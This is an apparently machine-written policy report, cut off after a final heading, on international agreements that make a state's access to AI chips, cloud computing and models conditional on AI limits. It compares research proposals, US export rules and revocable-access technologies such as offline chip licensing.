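# Withdrawing access to AI chips and computing power as the penalty for breaking an AI agreement

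## What is a chip-access snapback clause?

A chip-access snapback clause is a term in an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that makes a state's supply of advanced chips depend on how it behaves. A supplier state (one whose firms make AI chips, or something needed to make them) lifts its restrictions on chip sales. A recipient state receives the chips, cloud computing that runs on them, or finished AI models, and in return accepts limits on the AI it develops. If the recipient breaks those limits, the restrictions return without new negotiations, because both sides agreed to this when they signed.

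In the simplest case, the recipient promises never to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation and lets inspectors into its data centres to check. Its firms can buy chips freely as long as the inspectors find nothing wrong. If the inspectors find a forbidden training run, the supplier state stops approving sales. Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that include parts of this arrangement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that three included export controls on AI chips, mainly to keep new chips inside monitored facilities.

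The word "snapback" comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, any permanent Council member still in the deal could restore the sanctions by proposing a resolution to keep them lifted and then vetoing it. No other member could block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began that process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

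Under ordinary export controls, a government can tighten or loosen the rules whenever it likes and for any reason. The United States did both with chips in 2025. Under a snapback clause, the supplier state gives up part of that freedom by committing to sell while the recipient complies with the agreement and to stop if the recipient breaks it.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built to perform a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors. Training means running a model on a huge amount of data and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations,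 or FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, so a single H100 would take nearly 16,000 years to complete that run. Finishing in ninety days would take some 64,000 H100s at full speed, and more in practice, because real clusters run well below their peak. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre serving Anthropic and Amazon has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion.

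This need for hardware is one reason to attach a penalty to chips. Another, given by Sastry and colleagues, is that chips are physical objects that a seller can decline to ship, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Sellers can also count chips, so an agreement can specify a quantity. But withdrawing chips would have little effect on some specialised systems, including military ones, which Sastry and colleagues caution could pose major risks with little computing power.

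### Export licences

The legal tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send listed goods, software or services to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences for chips. It keeps a list of controlled items and a separate Entity List of foreign organisations it regards as a security or foreign-policy concern. A seller whose product or customer falls under the rules must apply for a licence. BIS then decides case by case, or under a standing presumption that it will approve or refuse.

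The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration later rescinded, set different licensing terms for three groups of countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), 18 close partners of the United States needed no licence. Most other countries could expect approval for vetted data centres, up to a ceiling on total computing power. China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal. A snapback would move a recipient from expected approval back to expected refusal.

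### The supply chain and who can block it

Very few companies are involved in making a frontier AI chip. Nvidia and its American rivals AMD, Google and Amazon design their chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculating. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a process called CoWoS packaging. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

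A few companies dominate every step. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most relevant generations of logic (3 and 5 nanometres) and essentially controls CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. In high-bandwidth memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent for the second quarter of 2026 (rounded). The four American design firms were still taking 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS output after TSMC's expansion in 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates their share by value at above 90 percent for the whole of that year.

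| Step | Governments that can refuse | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Design (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon) | United States | Sales of finished chips, at once |
| Fabrication and packaging (TSMC) | Taiwan, and the United States through its rules on foreign-made goods | Production of chips that the recipient's own firms have designed |
| High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea and the United States | Assembly of AI chips in the recipient's own factories |
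| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (ASML) | Netherlands, on terms negotiated with the United States | Construction of new leading-edge factories, over years |

US export controls extend to foreign firms through the foreign-produced direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that those firms make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm using such inputs to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It widened the rule again in 2024, applying new controls on high-bandwidth memory to South Korean firms operating in China.

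High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging have almost no use outside AI, so withholding them would be more targeted than withholding wafers. The four American designers used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used much of the rest, so a general refusal to supply wafers would also disrupt production of those goods.

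Since a chip needs every one of these inputs, one determined government can often block the supply by itself. Guaranteeing supply is harder, because every government in the supply chain has to keep cooperating. A recipient that signs an agreement with the United States also depends on Taiwan and South Korea to keep the goods moving.

The concentration may not last, either. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, raised its share of the wider memory-chip market from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026. It aims to produce high-bandwidth memory from the end of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026). This memory is difficult to make and CXMT has not yet mass-produced it, but a recipient with its own supply has less to lose from a refusal.

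### Stock and flow

Restored export controls affect only the flow of new chips that reach a state each year, not the stock it already has. Chips already in its data centres stay there and keep working unless the supplier has kept another way to control them.

Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which owners in China hold 1.12 million. The chips in China are many times the number needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's, even allowing for weaker chips among them and the difficulty of gathering enough in one place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. A recipient that rents from such companies instead of buying chips doesn't add to its own stock.

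The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales grow steadily at that rate, roughly 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the latest twelve months. A state that stops receiving deliveries would therefore fall behind quickly, even though it keeps the chips it already has.

### Deterring, punishing, preventing

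Whether a cut-off works depends on what the parties want from it. If they want to deter a breach, the recipient must expect to lose more from missed deliveries than it would gain by breaking the limits. The penalty is the loss of future deliveries, so the more a state plans to expand its computing power, the more it puts at risk. The recipient must also believe the threat, and it may well doubt a supplier state whose own firms profit from the sales.

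Punishment after a breach harms the violator even if it undoes none of the breach. It does so whatever has happened to the forbidden model, and it shows the other parties that the penalty is real.

Preventing the violator from finishing is much harder. Suppose a recipient has 100,000 H100s and has started a ninety-day training run on them. Halting shipments on the tenth day would have almost no effect, because the run needs no more chips. A cut-off can prevent a breach only if the violator still needs more hardware than it has, perhaps to train a larger successor or to serve the finished model to millions of users. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run it.

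These aims can conflict. Large deliveries give the recipient more to lose next year, but they also give it the chips to complete a forbidden training run before then. A supplier that cares most about prevention would deliver slowly or rent out computing power from its own territory, but either choice makes the offer less attractive.

### Two claims to test

The case for using chip access as a penalty rests on two claims. The first is that a state's dependence on foreign hardware makes a chip cut-off easier to enforce than sanctions on oil or finance. A sanctioned state can often find another oil seller or another way to move money, but the best AI chips depend on one foundry and three memory makers. Yet this concentration has not fully cut China off. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese firms not listed under US export controls that may help listed firms obtain what they cannot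 buy themselves, and American companies that designed new chips to fall just below the legal limits. Epoch AI has also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

The other claim is that chips are hard to stockpile, so a recipient cannot avoid the penalty by buying extra chips before it cheats. This claim has some merit. A stockpile of old chips soon provides little computing power compared with newer and larger fleets. Spare chips are also scarce because all three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

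But buyers have stockpiled when they saw a cut-off coming. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed that market. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to write its rules, which can alert buyers, and that temporary licences can let sales continue after the rules take effect. It adds that terms China set for Nvidia in a 2020 antitrust review oblige the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Those buyers had to guess when sales would end, whereas a state that signs a snapback clause knows the penalty from the first day, can buy freely in the meantime, and chooses when to commit the breach.

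## Who has proposed trading chip access for limits on AI?

Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers, not governments. Four publications between 2023 and 2025 describe agreements under which states could buy AI chips if they accepted common rules on AI. The proposed agreements borrow heavily from existing arrangements on nuclear material and money laundering. The publications cover how to keep chips from outsiders in far more detail than how to withdraw access from a member that cheats. They therefore contain little on snapback clauses, which apply to states that have already joined and already have chips.

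### A club of certified states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose laws and regulators met minimum safety standards for frontier AI. Those regulators would deal with individual companies. The certificate would cover the state's whole jurisdiction, so every firm in the country could lose access to foreign markets if the regulator was lax.

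*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a scheme for certifying states. Firms in certified states could trade AI products and inputs freely with one another. To be certified, a state would have to ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified jurisdiction had entered their supply chain. The standards for certification could also include a ban on exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

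The import ban would put pressure even on a state that makes its own chips, because its firms would still lose foreign customers. It would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers can identify a crate of processors but would struggle to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped to design a car or write its software.

One model for the scheme is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them as risky. A listed country can usually get off the list by carrying out an agreed plan of reforms. Trager and colleagues also draw on the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping. States follow the standards of such bodies largely because they want to do business with the other members.

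*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each member chooses its own trade restrictions against uncertified states. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its domestic law before it can obtain a certificate. The choice affects how severe exclusion would be, because governments normally have to act together to impose sanctions, and each has a reason to leave it to the others. If the restrictions were already in every member's law, governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

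The organisation could be fairly easy to join. Trager and colleagues suggest that it offer to monitor firms directly for states that lack the capacity to do so, and that it or a sister body share safe AI technology. They want its board to include states with frontier AI companies, states without them, and experts from outside government, partly to stop members from using it for unrelated political ends. If a broad agreement proves impossible, a few states could start and admit others later.

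The scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues define this as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, where they expect slower progress. Under this definition, a state could train a dangerous model in a military programme without risking its certificate, and might even do so with the help of chips it had imported as a member in good standing.

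### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain centred on AI hardware. Its title recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which committed the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would require any frontier AI system developed or deployed on their territory to meet common safety standards. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially in the Global South. All members would coordinate their export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and model weights, so that non-members could not undercut them.

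O'Keefe leaves much of what recipient states would get to negotiation. He lists subsidised access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. He wants likely recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them. Some of them feel that benefit-sharing under nuclear agreements fell short of its promises, and China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

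This generosity could defeat the agreement's purpose. O'Keefe warns that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, then defect and keep both. Benefits would therefore have to help a state while it remains a member but not after it defects. He calls for technical and political tools that could achieve this but does not design them, and he treats controls built into exported chips as a more speculative option.

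O'Keefe thinks the plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. A government may be less willing to police its own military projects, or a national champion whose work it considers important to its security. He also notes that the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect, because AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A cut-off would therefore hurt hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses as well as the forbidden project.

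*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, written September 2024, posted July 2025) proposes a narrower exchange called a Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if it regulated frontier AI to the standard of a new International AI Agency and tracked the chips on its territory. Belfield suggests the same bargain within each country, where the government could stop a company from accumulating chips if it refused to follow the safety rules.

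His model is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). As he describes it, the article restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new AI agency would likewise help to write the safeguards and monitor compliance, and the states that make chips would refuse to export them to states that did not comply.

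Very few states would have to take part. Belfield counts five places that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He and his co-authors estimate that the agreement would cover less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so it would leave most of the chip trade alone.

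Belfield expects these producers to cooperate to protect their own safety and firms. If they regulate frontier AI at home, they will not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. He would still introduce the penalty slowly. Producers would first register advanced chips, then trace who had held them and audit the sellers, and later require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

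Belfield raises several objections to his own plan. Refusing chips gives a state reasons to smuggle them, build its own, or find methods that need fewer. The agreement would also divide the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not, a long-standing complaint about the NPT. Large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent it.

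China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that the export controls in force when he wrote cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Belfield thinks the new agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. China would then have to satisfy an inspectorate in which it had no vote to get chips.

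### Chip sales under a general halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

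The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods because they would let developers do more with the same computation.

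Members could keep their chips, buy new ones and go on running existing models. Under Article VI, chip sales within and between member states would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial. A new technical body would have to authorise and track every sale. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, where inspectors would monitor its use, but Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too.

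The terms for chipmaking equipment are stricter. Even a member could buy it only with the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, which at first consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They especially want to prevent a state from joining, building its own chip supply chain and then leaving. The Council could also limit the world's annual chip production so that no member had enough chips to break out of the agreement quickly.

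Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is difficult to include as a party because of its political status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's rules without joining, as it has done with the NPT. International inspectors already check Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

A halt this strict also makes the chips offered under the agreement less valuable. A state that may not train a frontier model has less use for another 100,000 chips, so it loses less if deliveries stop. It might still want the chips to run existing models for large numbers of people. Members of the agreements that O'Keefe and Belfield propose could continue frontier development under regulation, so they would have more to lose from a cut-off.

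### What happens to a member that breaks the rules

Withdrawing access requires proof of a breach. This is comparatively simple under the MIRI draft, because inspectors can compare a training run with a numerical limit. In an urgent case, the technical body's director can change the training limits immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Under the other proposals, a breach depends on whether a state regulates its companies well enough. That is a matter of judgement and degree, so it suits periodic reviews better than a sudden penalty.

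Under the MIRI draft, a member first raises a concern with the state it suspects. That state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can, but does not have to, impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The article on chip sales does not explicitly remove a violator's presumption of approval.

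The voting rule makes collective punishment even less likely. All of the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against itself. Each could also block a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own soil. The technical body, which has to approve every transfer, might hold up a shipment, but each Council member can veto its decisions. In the Iran nuclear deal, by contrast, the veto restored penalties instead of blocking them. Under the MIRI draft, states without a seat on the Council are the most exposed to collective penalties.

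But a state that supplies chips would not have to wait for the Council. Article XII lets any member act alone to prevent superintelligence. It lists trade restrictions among the measures to try first and allows cyberattacks or military force as a last resort. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A forbidden training run would therefore give the United States grounds to stop selling chips to the violator, whatever the Council decided, but would not oblige it to do so.

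On paper, the draft treats a state that leaves openly more harshly than one that stays and cheats. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either move all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. As a non-member, it would then face a presumption of denial. A government planning a forbidden run would thus have a reason to remain a member and hide the run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to leaving are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which withdrew from the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention switches that would let members shut off each other's chips, but do not make them a condition of membership.

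Under O'Keefe's framework, experts would inspect states for compliance and other members would review them. The most influential states would also use their own intelligence work and diplomacy. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe does not say who would vote on expulsion or how an expelled state could rejoin, but he suggests that members may want formal procedures to restrain powerful states from acting alone. These procedures would protect recipients from being cut off arbitrarily, but would also delay action when a cut-off was justified.

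Belfield gives the clearest account of how a country might regain access. He writes that exclusion need not be permanent, because the participating states can reassess a country that comes into compliance. The final decision would still be theirs, so a country could shut down its forbidden project, reopen its data centres to inspectors and still be left waiting for chips. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a state would presumably regain its trade by earning back its certificate, as a country leaves the task force's list after reforming its controls.

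### The AI Diffusion Rule

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest a government has come to a written schedule of conditional access. It sorted countries into three groups and limited most countries in the middle group to roughly the computing power of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with separate allowances for vetted data-centre operators. The Biden administration offered to double a country's limit if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with those of the United States.

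Matching Grok 4's training run in ninety days would have taken about 64,000 H100s running at full speed. A country could in theory have done that under the higher limit of 100,000 H100s, but not under the limit of 50,000.

The rule also required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless its developer had already published them. Without this control, a country that could not buy enough chips to train a model might have obtained a trained one instead.

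But the United States alone wrote the rule and could change it, so it was not an agreement. Its conditions mainly concerned security and the diversion of chips to countries such as China, and it set no general limit on the models a recipient could train. A government that reformed its export controls to earn the higher limit had no guarantee that the offer would last. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

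The Commerce Department then drafted another framework, which would have tied chip exports to investment by foreign companies. It submitted the draft in late February 2026 and later withdrew it. An American official said the draft had never got past an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*.

American policy has meanwhile moved towards exporting complete AI systems. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages covering the full range of AI technology. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as one half of a new strategy, with tighter, tiered reviews of advanced chip sales as the other. The packages would bring American infrastructure, and in some cases American security standards, to foreign markets.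 Recipients would depend more on the United States, which might make a later cut-off more painful, but the packages are meant to gain commercial and strategic influence rather than to limit what recipients train.

Some analysts would not base an agreement on chips alone. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers have adapted their methods, enforcement has gaps and the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to regulate it. It recommends several layers of control, which could include thresholds on training computation and restrictions on how finished models are used. These criticisms concern countries that never agreed to American controls. A member that kept to the agreement would have little reason to smuggle chips, but one that broke it would be cut off like those countries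 and could turn to the same smugglers.

### Which proposals have an automatic trigger

Under all four proposals, a state loses access to chips only after someone decides that it has broken the rules.

Trager and colleagues propose the most automatic penalty. In the strong form of their scheme, a state that lost its certificate would immediately face the trade restrictions already written into other members' laws. These would stop chip sales only if members had made banning chip exports to uncertified states a condition of certification, which the proposal leaves optional. Belfield's agreement bars exports to any state not found compliant, so an adverse finding should end them, but he sets no deadline or procedure for doing so.

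O'Keefe and the MIRI draft only imply that a violator would lose access to new chips. The MIRI draft does require a member to power off chips already in use if the technical body cannot verify what they are doing. The Diffusion Rule set no limits on AI, so it had no provision for cutting off access when such limits were breached.

| Proposal | What members get | What they accept | Who judges compliance | What a violator loses | How access returns | Automatic stop to chip sales |
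|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues: jurisdictional certification | Free trade in AI goods and inputs | Minimum standards for civilian AI | International AI Organization | Export markets and, optionally, chip imports | New certificate (implied) | After loss of the certificate, if national laws include a chip ban |
| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Frontier hardware and software, and shared benefits | Safety regulation and export controls | Inspectors and other members | Frontier hardware and software, on expulsion | No terms | Implied only |
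| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Large imports of advanced chips | Agency safeguards and chip tracking | International AI Agency and participating states | Further imports of advanced chips | Reassessment after a return to compliance | After an adverse finding, with no set procedure |
| Scher and colleagues: MIRI draft | Presumed approval for chip purchases | A ban on large training runs, monitoring and research limits | Executive Council, by consensus | Whatever the Council chooses, possibly existing hardware | No terms for chip sales | Implied only |
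| AI Diffusion Rule | Licences up to a national limit | Security and export-control conditions | United States | Licences, at American discretion | American discretion | None |

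## What can be taken back once it has been given?

The proposed agreements offer recipients finished models, cloud computing and money as well as chips. A supplier can take some of these back within hours and others never, depending mainly on who holds them while the recipient uses them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access. Once a recipient has taken possession of something, the supplier can only refuse to send more, unless it built a control into what it delivered.

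### Resources, access and proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), divides what leading AI states could share into three groups. Resources are the computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods used to develop AI. Access means the use of finished systems, whether through an application, a programming interface (API) that connects the customer's own software to the model, or downloaded weights. Proceeds are money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

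A supplier can withdraw some resources and some kinds of model access after providing them, but not others. It can switch off a cloud computing service but not chips it has already delivered. Similarly, a model's owner can cut off access through an API, but loses that control once someone has downloaded the weights.

Financial support can be only partly withdrawn. A donor can stop the next payment but cannot recover money the recipient has already spent, which may have gone toward AI hardware. Dennis and colleagues describe an international fund that would hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund could suspend a violator's dividends while keeping the shares.

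The table ranks the other forms of access from easiest to hardest to withdraw. The times cover only the withdrawal. The parties would first have to establish that a breach had occurred, which could take much longer.

| What the recipient has | How the supplier withdraws it | Time until the recipient feels it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on its owner's servers | The owner disables the account | Minutes to hours | Past answers, and any model it trained on them |
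| Rented cloud computing | The provider suspends the account | Hours | Whatever it copied out beforehand, including trained weights |
| Delivered chips with a licence lock (not yet on the market) | The licensing authority declines to renew | Days to months, when the current allowance runs out | Hardware it cannot use unless it defeats the lock |
| Future chip shipments | The government refuses export licences | Months to years, although sales stop at once | Every chip already delivered |
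| Spare parts, software updates and servicing | The vendor ends its support | Months to years, as machines fail and software ages | Working machines and installed software |
| Delivered chips without a lock | No means short of removing or destroying them | Never | All of the chips |
| Downloaded model weights | No means | Never | The whole model |

### Models and computing on the provider's machines

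When a customer uses a model through an API, every request goes to the owner's servers, which check the customer's account before responding. If the owner disables the account, the next request fails. Any product the customer built on the model stops working until the customer replaces the model.

A customer that loses access still has the answers it received, and it may have used them to train its own model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that this technique, called distillation, can produce comparable abilities with much less computation. A customer that expects to lose access therefore has a reason to start distilling early.

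A provider can withdraw rented computing by stopping the customer's jobs and refusing new ones. Unlike a halt in chip shipments, this can stop a training run that has already begun. The violator may have downloaded a partly trained model, but would need other chips to finish training it.

Cloud providers may also be able to detect the breach themselves. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Ansari rates refusing cloud access as a tool governments could use today. Its main weakness is that a customer can move to a provider in another country or to its own machines.

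These measures are also easy to abuse because they work quickly. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign models for public services and economic growth. The supplier state could then threaten to withdraw the models over a policy dispute unrelated to AI safety.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy soon after the European Union included it in its sanctions of 18 July. Nayara operates India's second-largest single-site oil refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of the company. The dispute involved email, file storage and office software, but a provider of AI computing could cut off a customer in the same way.

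Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions and cut Nayara off from its own data, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). In the meantime, Nayara switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Rediff could handle basic email but could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports.

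Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, two days after the court issued notice of the case and before the scheduled hearing. The court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, according to the company's account in WorldECR (2025). The lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the reversal. Lawfare reports that Microsoft had told Reuters it was discussing with the EU how to continue service, and notes that the EU had long objected to this kind of power in American hands.

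The cut-off was quick, and losing its stored files made it hard for the customer to replace the service at once. But the cut-off lasted less than two weeks, and a court in the customer's country became involved. A provider with offices, contracts and other customers in a recipient state will have to consider them before enforcing a foreign government's decision.

Losing the software was also only part of Nayara's trouble. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's reduced output to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

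Some cloud customers have begun to protect themselves against being cut off. In November 2025 the German software company SAP signed an agreement with Microsoft covering government clients of SAP's Delos Cloud. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that SAP will keep Microsoft's services running for these clients even if a foreign government tries to cut them off. The agreement followed American sanctions on an international court in The Hague. If a recipient state made a similar arrangement for AI computing, the supplier state could no longer count on shutting it off quickly, even though the recipient was formally renting it.

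### Shipments, servicing and weights

Chips already exported keep running after export controls are restored, but the vendor can add some pressure by ending its support for them. AI chips depend on drivers and other software that their makers update often, and large clusters need a steady supply of replacement parts. Without support, an operator can keep using the software it has and repair machines with parts from broken ones, but it may struggle to run newer kinds of model and will miss security fixes. The cluster would probably shrink gradually, so ending support would come too late to stop a training run that takes three months.

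Downloaded weights cannot be taken back, because their holder can run them without contacting the developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware. The supplier can withhold later versions, so the downloaded model will fall behind newer ones, but it remains as capable as it was on the day of the breach. Knowledge of training methods cannot be taken back either, nor can the skills of engineers who trained abroad and went home.

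One proposed technology could make some weights revocable. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe "model locking", in which a chip encrypts a model's weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt them. They cite an estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. A supplier might deliver models in this form and keep the keys, but it would lose control if the unencrypted weights leaked even once.

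### Offline licensing

Delivered chips would move up the ranking if they stopped working without regular permission. The best-known design for this is offline licensing, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip. With this key the chip can check the authority's digital signature but cannot produce one.
2. The chip starts with an allowance, measured in operations, and counts down as it works.
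3. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows drastically.
4. To get more, the owner sends the authority a request containing a random number that the chip has just generated.
5. If the authority approves, it signs a new licence for that number. The chip checks the signature and adds the new allowance. An old licence will not work again, because it carries the wrong number.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can carry the request and the licence on a memory stick. The authority withdraws access by not signing the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any command to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a licence it needs.

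The size of the allowance determines how quickly the penalty takes effect. An H100 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in thirty days. Suppose a recipient has 64,000 H100s, enough to match Grok 4's training run in ninety days, and starts a forbidden run just after renewing every licence. It could complete a third of the run before the chips stopped if allowances lasted thirty days, or about 8 percent if they lasted a week. A recipient with 192,000 chips could finish the whole run on thirty-day allowances, so the authority would have to shorten the allowances as the fleet grew.

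An owner could save a chip's allowance for later by leaving the chip idle. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI systems in use, avoids this by giving each licence an expiry date as well as a budget. It also leaves the slower decision to renew a licence to people, because hardware cannot determine whether anyone has caused harm, while the chip enforces the licence automatically.

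Intel already sells a similar service, On Demand, which lets customers activate extra features on processors they have bought. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an AI chip with an expired licence would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance.

A full shutdown would also cut off harmless users of the same chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers it too drastic for this reason and proposes hardware that slows AI work by adjustable amounts. A supplier could then match the slowdown to the seriousness of the breach, although even a mild slowdown would affect ordinary users.

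### Checking where the chips are

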